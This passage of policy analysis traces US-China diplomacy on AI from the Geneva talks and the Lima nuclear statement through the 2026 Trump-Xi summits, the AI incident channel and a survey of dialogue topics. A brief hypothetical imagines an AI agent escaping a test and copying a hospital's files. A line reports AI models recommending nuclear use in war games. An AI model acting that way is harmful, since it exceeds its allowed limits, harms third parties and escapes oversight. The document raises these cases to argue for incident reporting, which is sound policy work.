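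The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement on talks "a modest deliverable". Some observers had hoped for a joint pledge on AI and nuclear weapons at the summit itself, but the presidents took another year to agree on one. The subject had looked easy, and one expert said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree".

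### Two agendas in Geneva

In April 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold the first session. The two governments announced different agendas. The White House said the delegations would discuss how each country understood and handled the risks of advanced AI systems. The Chinese agenda, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), also included global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase broad enough to include chips.

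Before the talks, an American official told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" and ruled out joint research, according to Martina and Hunnicutt in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. In another briefing, reported in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, officials said the talks would not aim at any particular result.

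The delegations met on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The American team included the Commerce Department, which administered the chip controls and housed the new US AI Safety Institute.

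The White House summarized the talks in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and the Chinese government published its own summary in English as *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | American summary | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks and governance, and AI's economic and social uses |
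| World rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy systems | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Neither government reported the other's complaint. Both left out nuclear weapons, and neither gave a date for a second session.

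### Why China would not leave chips outside

Ryan Hass, a former White House official who directs the Brookings Institution's China centre, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and outcome. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. They say the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

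The lists of participants only partly support this. Four of the Chinese agencies deal with technology or industry, and Chhabra and Center were themselves policy officials. The delegations differed more clearly in who led them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing treated the AI talks as one way to support the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, whereas Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

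Better preparation might have made the meeting calmer, but China also had a substantive reason to raise export controls. Karman Lucero, a China specialist at Yale Law School, writes in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* that China resisted American efforts to separate AI risks from the controls. Many Chinese experts thought those risks abstract or distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Some suspected that Washington was using safety to lock China into second place. In the terms used earlier, *g* looked small to Beijing and *s* looked negative, because a cordial discussion of safety would have let Washington show the world that it could restrict China's AI industry while cooperating with China on AI.

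China attended the talks and objected to the chip controls, but did not make lifting them a condition for talking, so this was a weaker form of linkage than Gorbachev's at Reykjavik. The controls stayed in place. This mattered little in Geneva, where nobody was trying to sign anything, but it would have mattered more in a negotiation over a text.

### One sentence in Lima

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in June 2023 that the United States would seek a global accord to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons. American policy already required this. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls that the negotiations with China took more than a year, and writes that no agreement with Beijing is easy. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk. Accepting the wording would also show a difference between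 China and its closest partner, Russia, which had opposed similar wording in international bodies.

As late as September 2024, China declined to endorse a Seoul conference's declaration on military AI, which called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. At their last meeting, on 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed the narrower need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). That sentence appears in a paragraph about AI but does not mention AI itself.

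The presidents signed no document. Each government put the nuclear sentence in its own account of the meeting, but Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* shows that the surrounding text differs. In the American account, the presidents also affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve safety, and to develop military AI prudently. The English version of the Chinese account includes neither of these points. Xi also criticised "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for its technology controls, at the meeting.

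Taken literally, the sentence commits each government to very little. Both governments affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising an action, and neither agreed to change its procedures, report on them or consult the other. The clearest breach would be letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon by itself.

### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima sentence does not cover early warning, so either country could let an AI system decide whether an attack is under way. A president would still make the final decision, but could depend entirely on machines for the information behind it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with many more missiles.

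It also leaves out decision support, meaning software that compares options and recommends one. In an invented example, a commander working from independent evidence might accept one false alarm in 1,000, but one in 100 when an AI system he trusts endorses the alarm. He would then be ten times as likely to accept a false alarm, even though a human still makes every decision. Wilson (2024), in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear*, notes that AI models have tended to recommend using nuclear weapons in war games.

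Wider rules would be difficult to write. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and that some uses could be beneficial. For example, an AI system that recognised sunlight on clouds would make a false alarm less likely. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) proposes dividing the path to a launch into steps and identifying the risk at each one, so that the two governments could agree where to set limits.

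The sentence does not provide for verification either. The SALT negotiators could rely on satellites to count missile silos, but satellite images cannot show whether a person or a program gives the final order. An inspector would have to study the command system itself, which is among both countries' most closely guarded secrets. Even then, Sullivan notes, it is hard to determine everything an algorithm can do.

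These omissions meant that each side gave up little. Neither leader wanted to give up his own authority over nuclear weapons, and the statement did not cover the size of either arsenal, other military uses of AI, or chips. Sullivan said the same day that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing over control, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The main drawback for China was a visible difference with Russia, which slowed the talks but did not stop them.

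### A foundation or only a declaration?

Sullivan defended the statement for what it might lead to, telling reporters, "You need to start somewhere." He thought the greater long-term danger was two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything in either field. When proposing the next step, officials on both sides could now quote a text their leaders had approved. Sun thinks Britain, France and Russia could also be asked to adopt the same principle.

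A public principle may also have some effect at home, because an officer or engineer who objects to an automated launch system can cite the president's words. This matters more if a future crisis makes automation tempting, for instance because faster missiles leave less time to decide.

Critics can answer that the statement changed nobody's behaviour. Wilson stresses that it is not binding and that nothing guaranteed a formal agreement would follow. MacCarthy and Schonander describe it as a parallel declaration, in which each country announced a restraint it favoured for its own reasons and would have kept whatever the other did. The negotiators bargained over when and how to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. MacCarthy and Schonander regard this as a good model for later talks because neither government has to trust the other.

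A joint statement like the one from Lima is a sound way to announce a policy both countries already have, but it doesn't help where one of them would rather do something else. The arms treaties were useful because they restrained governments that might otherwise have gone further. On the evidence so far, the Lima statement showed that Beijing and Washington could agree on a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons while they fought over chips, but it did not yet show that they could agree to a limit on what either would otherwise do.

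The chip dispute continued. On 2 December, sixteen days after the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced memory used with AI chips and added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day, but neither government withdrew the nuclear statement.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

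The United States and China had more success that year in the UN General Assembly, where each led a resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's.

The American resolution, adopted on 21 March 2024, concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It encourages governments to develop safeguards, asks them not to use AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law, and calls for help for poorer countries. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, puts that help first. It calls for cooperation on training, research and infrastructure, and for a business environment that is fair, open and "non-discriminatory". A Chinese diplomat could read "non-discriminatory" as a criticism of export controls, and an American diplomat could still support the wording because it names no country and requires no change in the controls.

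More than 120 countries co-sponsored the first resolution and more than 140 the second, and the General Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither covers military AI or is legally binding. Together they look like a small trade across issues of the kind Tollison and Willett described, with American language on safety balanced by Chinese language on development, but there is no public evidence that the two governments arranged one.

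Agreement was easier at the UN than in Geneva because drafters could satisfy both governments with general wording, and dozens of other countries wanted a result. But that wording required no specific action from anyone, and the resolutions created no procedure through which Washington and Beijing could discuss a dangerous AI system.

### How the talks lapsed

In August 2024 Sullivan spent 14 hours in meetings in Beijing. Afterwards the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) reported agreement on a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The quarrel over Taiwan that had halted the nuclear arms talks a month earlier had not halted the AI talks, but the second round did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025.

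The follow-up talks had already been delayed for eight months before the administration changed. The Geneva meeting had produced no calendar, working group or unfinished text that would have required officials to meet again. As the American election approached, the Chinese government also had little reason to negotiate with officials who might soon leave office. In Lima, Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that President-elect Donald Trump would carry out the agreement on AI.

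The new administration was lukewarm about a safety dialogue, according to Geopolitechs, and its dealings with China on AI centred on chip controls and access to computing power. In the spring of 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent. Trump and Xi spoke of cooperation on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, that October, but did not schedule further talks. The Geneva talks lapsed without a crisis or an announced withdrawal by either government. They had depended on two presidents and a few officials, and nobody was obliged to continue them after one president and his staff left office.

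### The experts who kept meeting

The Track II talks between Brookings and Tsinghua began in October 2019, under the first Trump administration, and continued under the second. Former officials, academics and technical experts met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic. Their shared glossary appeared in August 2024, after they found that they used the same words for different things.

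The American and Chinese experts had also agreed, before their presidents did, that humans should control nuclear launch decisions. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American group, mentioned this with pride in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a webinar held two months after the presidents met in Lima. The US government was already pressing for the idea, so his group cannot claim to have invented it. The group may have helped in Beijing by letting Chinese experts examine the wording before their government had to take a position, but no Chinese official has confirmed this.

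A second group, with better-known members, met by video in August 2024. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, spoke with a Chinese team that included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington (CPIFA, *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue*, 2024). Scientists met separately in the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

One advantage of Track II is that governments can deny any connection with what the experts propose. David Edelman, an American participant, adds that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and rely on outsiders to look for ideas. But the experts cannot commit anyone to anything. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who was at the first meeting in 2019, said in the webinar that the group had built understanding among its members, but tension between the two countries had limited its progress. In September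 2026, Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the governments had gone more than two years without an official conversation on AI.

### The six questions

1. Is the rule precise enough to be broken? Geneva produced no rule. The Lima sentence would be broken by a fully automatic launch, but "human control" has no agreed meaning short of that.

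2. Can each side check it without opening what the parties shelved? Checking it would not involve chips, but it would mean opening the nuclear command systems. Neither government has offered to do that.

3. Did it survive a crisis over the shelved matter? Both governments left the Lima statement standing through new chip controls and the tariff war of 2025. This is weak evidence of strength, because keeping it required no effort. The Geneva talks had stopped before the tariff war began.

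4. Was there displacement? The statement capped nothing that was growing, so there was nothing to displace. Both armies remained free to put AI into early warning, targeting and planning.

5. Did it lead to a further agreement? Not under Biden. Trump and Xi took up human involvement in military decisions in November 2026, but two years and a new set of negotiators separate the two statements.

6. What did the leaders' meeting add? It added nearly everything. Woodside created the talks, and Lima gave the negotiators a date by which to finish one sentence. Geneva fell midway between the two summits, with no leaders waiting for a result.

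## The three Trump–Xi summits of 2026 and the AI incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Unlike at the time of the Geneva talks, another leaders' meeting was nearly always coming up. In May their governments promised to talk about AI, in September they added a named dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and in November they reportedly reached an understanding about humans and military decisions. The United States kept its chip controls out of the talks and tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which went ahead anyway. The written results are slight. In each government's version, the published terms of the dialogue and the channel are three sentences long.

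### A dialogue that only Beijing announced

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in Chinese purchases of farm goods, and a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment, but it does not mention AI.

On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had discussed AI and agreed that their governments would hold talks on it, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. Geopolitechs observed at the time that Trump and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confirmed this only informally.

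The White House probably left the AI talks out of its fact sheet because it wrote the document for American farmers, workers and manufacturers, more than because China had overstated the agreement. As Fortune (2026) noted, the fact sheet also left out tariff cuts that China's commerce ministry had announced a day earlier. By the autumn, American officials were promoting both the tariff cuts and the AI talks.

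The fact sheet was also one-sided about export controls. China restricts exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and the fact sheet records that it will address American complaints about shortages. The document does not mention the American restrictions on chips. Observers had been watching for changes to these restrictions, and Fudan University in Shanghai describes speculation over whether Jensen Huang would travel with Trump. Huang was then the head of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers want. He was not on the White House's first list of 16 business leaders, but he boarded the president's plane when it stopped in Alaska to refuel.

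### The alert proposal in New York

In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. The talks, held on 20 September, also covered trade. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan offices lent by the bank JPMorgan.

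Bessent proposed that the United States and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a line of communication rather than a treaty, and said it would move the two leading AI powers "from opaque to more transparency", as Stanciuc reported. The American side had also planned to raise cyberattacks that use AI and the misuse of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It wanted AI companies in both countries to share information about threats. Greer said chip controls were excluded.

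China did not respond publicly to the American proposal. Li called the talks "not bad", and the official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal. Five days later, China accepted a version of the proposal.

Diplomats and White House technology advisers had led the delegations in Geneva, but in 2026 the two countries' senior economic negotiators took charge of AI. They had direct access to their presidents and were already meeting regularly, so the AI talks no longer needed a separate schedule. But the same people also bargain over tariffs and rare earths. A negotiator who wants something on AI can easily offer or withhold a trade concession to get it, which is the linkage that shelving is supposed to avoid.

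### Two vocabularies in Washington

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi said the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which is the closest the account comes to mentioning chip controls. He also repeated the old formula of seeking common ground while reserving differences. In the same account, Trump said AI concerned the future of humanity and the two countries should keep talking about it.

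The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages on AI together.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
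| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Most of the differences come from one term. Trump dislikes "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese government has not adopted it. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later uses the Chinese words for "super intelligence" only when summarizing what Trump said, while Xi speaks of artificial intelligence.

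This matters little as long as officials treat the two terms as synonyms. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Without a shared definition, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved was not that capable.

More importantly, Bessent's proposal in New York covered only incidents that amounted to national security events, but neither final text contains that condition, so the channel covers "incidents" of any size. The negotiators may have dropped it because they wanted a wider channel, or because they could not agree on what "national security events" meant.

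### What remains to settle

| Matter | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | An exchange of views, with one more due by or in November 2026 | Who leads it, what it covers and how often it meets |
| Incidents | The word itself | A definition, or a threshold of seriousness |
| Staffing | Nothing | Which offices send and receive, and at what hours |
| After an alert | Nothing | Any duty to acknowledge it, answer questions or act |
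| Legal status | Matching entries in two lists of results | A signed text, a procedure for disputes or an end date |

Reporters noticed the gaps at once. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) pointed out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of notice each side would give. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not name the staff or explain what would happen after an alert. Bessent had added only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models.

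The threshold for reporting incidents will determine how many messages the channel carries and how closely they are read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies in one country record 1,000 AI incidents a year. If their government reports all of them, it sends almost three messages a day, and the recipients soon stop reading closely. If it reports only the most serious one percent, it sends ten a year and each gets attention, but someone has to judge seriousness early, when the facts are least clear.

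Bessent's phrase about a country's own models raises another difficulty, because the company and government that would have to give a warning have reasons to withhold it. If an AI agent built by a company in one country escapes a test and begins copying files from a hospital in the other, the hospital sees an intruder and may suspect a foreign intelligence service. The company must notice what its agent is doing and tell its own government, which must then decide whether to admit it to a rival. The company has its reputation to protect, and the government doesn't want to reveal how its systems fail. A warning helps much less if it arrives after the victim has blamed a spy agency, so a rule on timing would be at least as useful as one on seriousness.

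The channel rests on two separate lists, as the 2015 promise on commercial espionage did, rather than on a signed text like the 1963 hotline memorandum. Under the current published terms, neither government has a stated duty to answer an AI alert.

### The agenda for November

On 10 November Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American organisation. He wanted to avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times, and expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command.

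The exchange on testing is the most promising item because it would give technical staff work to do between summits. But Bessent said only that he expected it, and testing is on neither list from September.

At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation in trade, technology and other fields and for careful handling of disagreements, and warned that the future was bright but the road winding, according to ifeng's *Bessent: US to focus on "super intelligence" with China at Shenzhen APEC meeting* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television. In the report's summary of Bessent's remarks, he puts common goals above competing interests in general. According to the English reports, he spoke more narrowly of recognising *where* common purpose must prevail over competing interests, which leaves room for competition elsewhere.

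It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there two days later. Yet neither the Chinese account of their meeting nor Bessent's description of it on American television mentions a session of the dialogue, a delegation or a date for the next session. A separate session may not have been necessary, since the September wording promises an "exchange" without specifying who must take part. If the two governments count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, they kept their promise, but it required little of them. If officials met quietly, the lack of an announcement would be a modest good sign, because working talks benefit from privacy.

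### Humans and military decisions in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November alongside the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quoted him describing it in two ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

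Bessent's two sentences describe different rules. Many warships carry guns that can shoot at an incoming missile without a person approving each target, because a person would be too slow. The first sentence would prohibit these guns, while the second would allow them because it covers only the launch of major operations. The second would also allow much more, such as an AI system choosing the targets once a human had ordered the attack.

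The Chinese account confirms neither version. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's safety risks, and make sure that AI always remains under human control. He had said much the same in September. The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents human control as Xi's own position rather than something the two leaders agreed on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

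For now, the understanding is known only from Bessent's account of a private conversation. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but both governments published the same sentence. China's silence does not show that Bessent invented the understanding. The White House did not announce the AI dialogue in May, but China did, and the dialogue turned out to be real.

The Chinese account also comes close to an official description of shelving disputes. In it, Xi said the two countries should lengthen their list of areas for cooperation, shorten their list of problems, and constructively manage the differences they could not yet resolve.

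### Four disputes outside the talks

Between May and November, four disputes could have stopped the AI talks.

The chip dispute intensified on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres outside China. This closes a way around the older rules, under which a Chinese company could rent time abroad on chips it was not allowed to buy. Bessent said that the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier chip, remained the best that Chinese companies could buy under licence, and that they were ordering few because they were trying to build their own.

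Xi still received Trump three days later. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention the chip controls, although it records Xi asking in general terms for each side to address the other's economic concerns. The Chinese accounts of his meetings with Biden in 2023 and 2024 had included his complaints about American technology restrictions. He may have complained privately in Shenzhen too, but leaving any complaint out of the published account made it easier to keep the AI talks separate from the dispute, which China had refused to do in Geneva.

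In the terms used earlier, *s* seems to have become less negative for Beijing. One likely reason is that Chinese companies now have some domestic chips, even if they are inferior. Another is that China can restrict rare earths if the United States presses too hard on chips. Its suspension of rare earth controls and a truce on tariffs were both due to end on 10 November. In Washington the two presidents endorsed extending their earlier economic arrangements. *g* has probably grown as well, because AI systems became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, and a serious accident looks less remote than it did to many Chinese experts at the time of Geneva.

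The second dispute was over espionage. In the autumn *The New York Times* reported that Huang had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation a smear. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. By 21 November, Reuters was describing Huang as Nvidia's former chief executive. Bessent said the presidents had not discussed the matter, but it affected the American argument over chips. In the wake of the scandal, he spoke publicly of differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department on restrictions, then played them down. The new controls came within days of that argument, though the timing alone does not prove the scandal caused them.

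Taiwan is the most dangerous of the four disputes, and the one that has stopped talks before. In May Xi suggested that differences over the island could put the two countries on a path to conflict, according to DW (2026). In September he asked Trump to keep to what he called the correct position of opposing Taiwanese independence. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States does not support independence, which is the older and weaker American wording. Before the Washington summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research institute, had urged Trump not to use arms sales to Taiwan as leverage in any negotiation with Beijing. It worried that a president who wanted a successful summit might trade away Taiwan's security to get one. Nothing in the AI texts suggests that Trump did so.

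The fourth dispute is over who should write global rules for AI. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in the city, which would among other things help poorer countries get access to AI. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world, according to Asia Times. The Trump administration rejects this approach. At the APEC summit on 19 November, the day he met Xi, Trump spoke against global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, to leave AI alone.

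Trump's rejection of global rules did not prevent bilateral talks. But unlike the other three disputes, which threaten the talks from outside, it limits what American negotiators may agree to. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. An exchange of warnings can fit within these limits, but Kratsios might see a binding threshold for incidents, or a common standard for testing models, as the first step toward the governance he opposes.

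The talks continued through all of this, but 2026 was a favourable year for them. China hosted a summit in November, the United States will host one in December, and each had promised to support the other's event. Calling off a meeting with Trump over the new chip rules would have spoiled Xi's own summit. A similar shock when neither leader had a meeting to protect, or a confrontation over Taiwan at any time, would test the talks better.

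### The Board of Trade, a parallel case

The two governments used the same method on tariffs. The Board of Trade they chartered in May manages trade in what the White House calls "non-sensitive goods", which excludes chips and other strategic products. The two countries plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from each other. China's cuts would include some farm products, and American cuts would apply mostly to consumer goods. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the board began work in the week of the September summit.

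Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, thought the two boards might be the most important result of the Beijing summit. It thought the trade board could give both sides a standing, low-key way to settle problems without a summit for every round, whereas the AI talks have no such arrangement.

Trade in ordinary goods is an easy subject for such a body because any importer can see whether customs officers still charge the old tariff. The line between ordinary and sensitive goods is less firm, because each government decides for itself which goods are sensitive and can remove a product from the talks by changing its mind. The sums are also modest, since the planned cuts would cover roughly 7 percent of American goods imports from China, based on the 2024 total of about $439 billion.

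Even so, the board moved slowly. American officials said before Shenzhen that they would announce no agreements about the board there, and Bessent had no details to give afterwards. The tariff cuts and the future of the truce now seem likely to wait for the fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the two governments need more than six months to cut tariffs on goods that neither considers strategic, it is not surprising that the AI channel has no staff list after two months. The Miami meeting will probably be mainly about trade, since the tariff cuts are unfinished, the United States as host has asked the G20 to stay out of AI, and Reuters listed tariffs as the two presidents' business.

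### A useful start, or a deliverable without content

Supporters of the AI dialogue mostly value the regular contact. CBS News reported that the Washington summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). State media expressed the same view before the summit, in articles such as China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). These official or semi-official sources were unlikely to say anything else during a state visit, but they do show that Beijing wanted its own public to expect something from the talks.

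MacCarthy and Schonander also favour the dialogue, but they think its success depends on questions the governments have left open. These include who attends, how the talks deal with open-weight models and Chinese access to American models, and how the talks relate to the chip controls. The last question implies that the chip dispute is not fully shelved, because the two sides still have to agree on how to leave it out. The specialists DigiChina consulted after the May summit were also unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

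Sceptical Chinese commentators and state media, as Asia Times summarised them in September, argued that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls on China whatever happened in the talks. Washington did tighten them within two months. The claim about its motive is harder to judge. Bessent says openly that American companies must stay ahead, but a government can want both to keep its lead and to avoid accidents.

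The texts support American sceptics. Nothing published since Kimmel's warning about unanswered calls obliges anyone to answer one. The Moscow hotline went into service in 1963, about ten weeks after negotiators signed its memorandum. The AI channel was nearly eight weeks old when EconoTimes found no public information about who would run it. The comparison is rough, because the hotline's negotiators had settled the cables, machines and other technical details before they signed. In 2026 the presidents announced the channel first and left the details for later. The presidents may also have agreed on more than they have published.

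The sceptics are right about the channel as it exists today, and the supporters have a reasonable case about what it could become. It would help to decide between them if the two governments agreed on a definition of an incident, each named an office to run the channel, and exchanged a test message on an ordinary day. None of these steps requires either government to make concessions on chips. If they have not taken them by the middle of 2027, the channel's newness will no longer be a good excuse.

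### The six questions, provisionally

1. Is the rule precise enough to be broken? Barely. The promise of an exchange by or in November has a date, though not a list of participants. The channel has neither a threshold nor a duty to reply. The military understanding exists in two American versions and no Chinese one.

2. Can each side check it without opening what the parties shelved? In part. A government will know whether the other answered its message, and it doesn't need to discuss chips to find out. It will not know about incidents that the other side chose not to report, unless the effects cross the border.

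3. Did it survive a crisis over the shelved matter? It survived new chip controls and a spying scandal, in a season when both leaders had summits to protect. It has not faced a crisis over Taiwan.

4. Was there displacement? The AI texts limit nothing, so they cannot have pushed activity elsewhere. The rivalry simply went on beside them, and in November it spread to rented computing power in other countries.

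5. Did it lead to a further agreement? Each summit added something to the one before, and Bessent hopes for an exchange on testing. The additions have so far been new subjects rather than firmer rules on the old ones.

6. What did the leaders' meeting add? It added the mandate, the deadlines and most of the content. Trump and Xi planned four meetings for 2026, an unusual number that depended on their hosting two large summits in the same year. After Miami that calendar runs out, and the published terms do not oblige officials to meet again.

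## Which AI risks can be discussed without opening the chip dispute

The published terms of the US–China AI dialogue do not list specific risks, and some risks are much easier than others to discuss while the chip dispute continues. Officials can compare ways of testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon without counting anyone's chips. They would have to count chips to check a limit on training large models, and some of the people most worried about AI think such a limit is the most important thing to agree on.

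### Thirteen people and twelve topics

Shortly before the Washington summit, the former diplomat Jay Kimmel published a small survey in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. He asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue on AI safety. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six took part in Track II talks or worked on AI safety. Each person scored every topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and on value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

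The former officials rated the feasibility of only two topics above 50 percent: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed on one sentence, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics were more urgent.

Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility with value:

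- the risk that AI models help someone to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Software flaws did not make this list, presumably because the respondents thought the topic less valuable than the others.

The survey is too small to rank twelve topics reliably. The "50 percent" threshold is probably 3, the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 5. If one of the seven officials had changed a score by one point, the group's average would have moved by 0.14, enough to move a borderline topic across that threshold. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals. The officials were all American, so their feasibility scores are partly guesses about what Beijing would accept.

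The difference between the two groups is more believable than any single score because it is in the same direction on nearly every topic. People who have taken part in official talks with China expect less of them. They may know better how such talks fail, or they may be judging a new subject by past disappointments. Track II participants have reason to believe in dialogue, since they spend a lot of time on it.

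### What the two countries have written, and what they could safely share

Kimmel took some of his topics from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), in which Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The team read them in the original languages, labelled 430 passages by the risk or remedy they discussed, and graded how far the two countries agreed on each. Two researchers graded each case separately and settled any differences by discussion.

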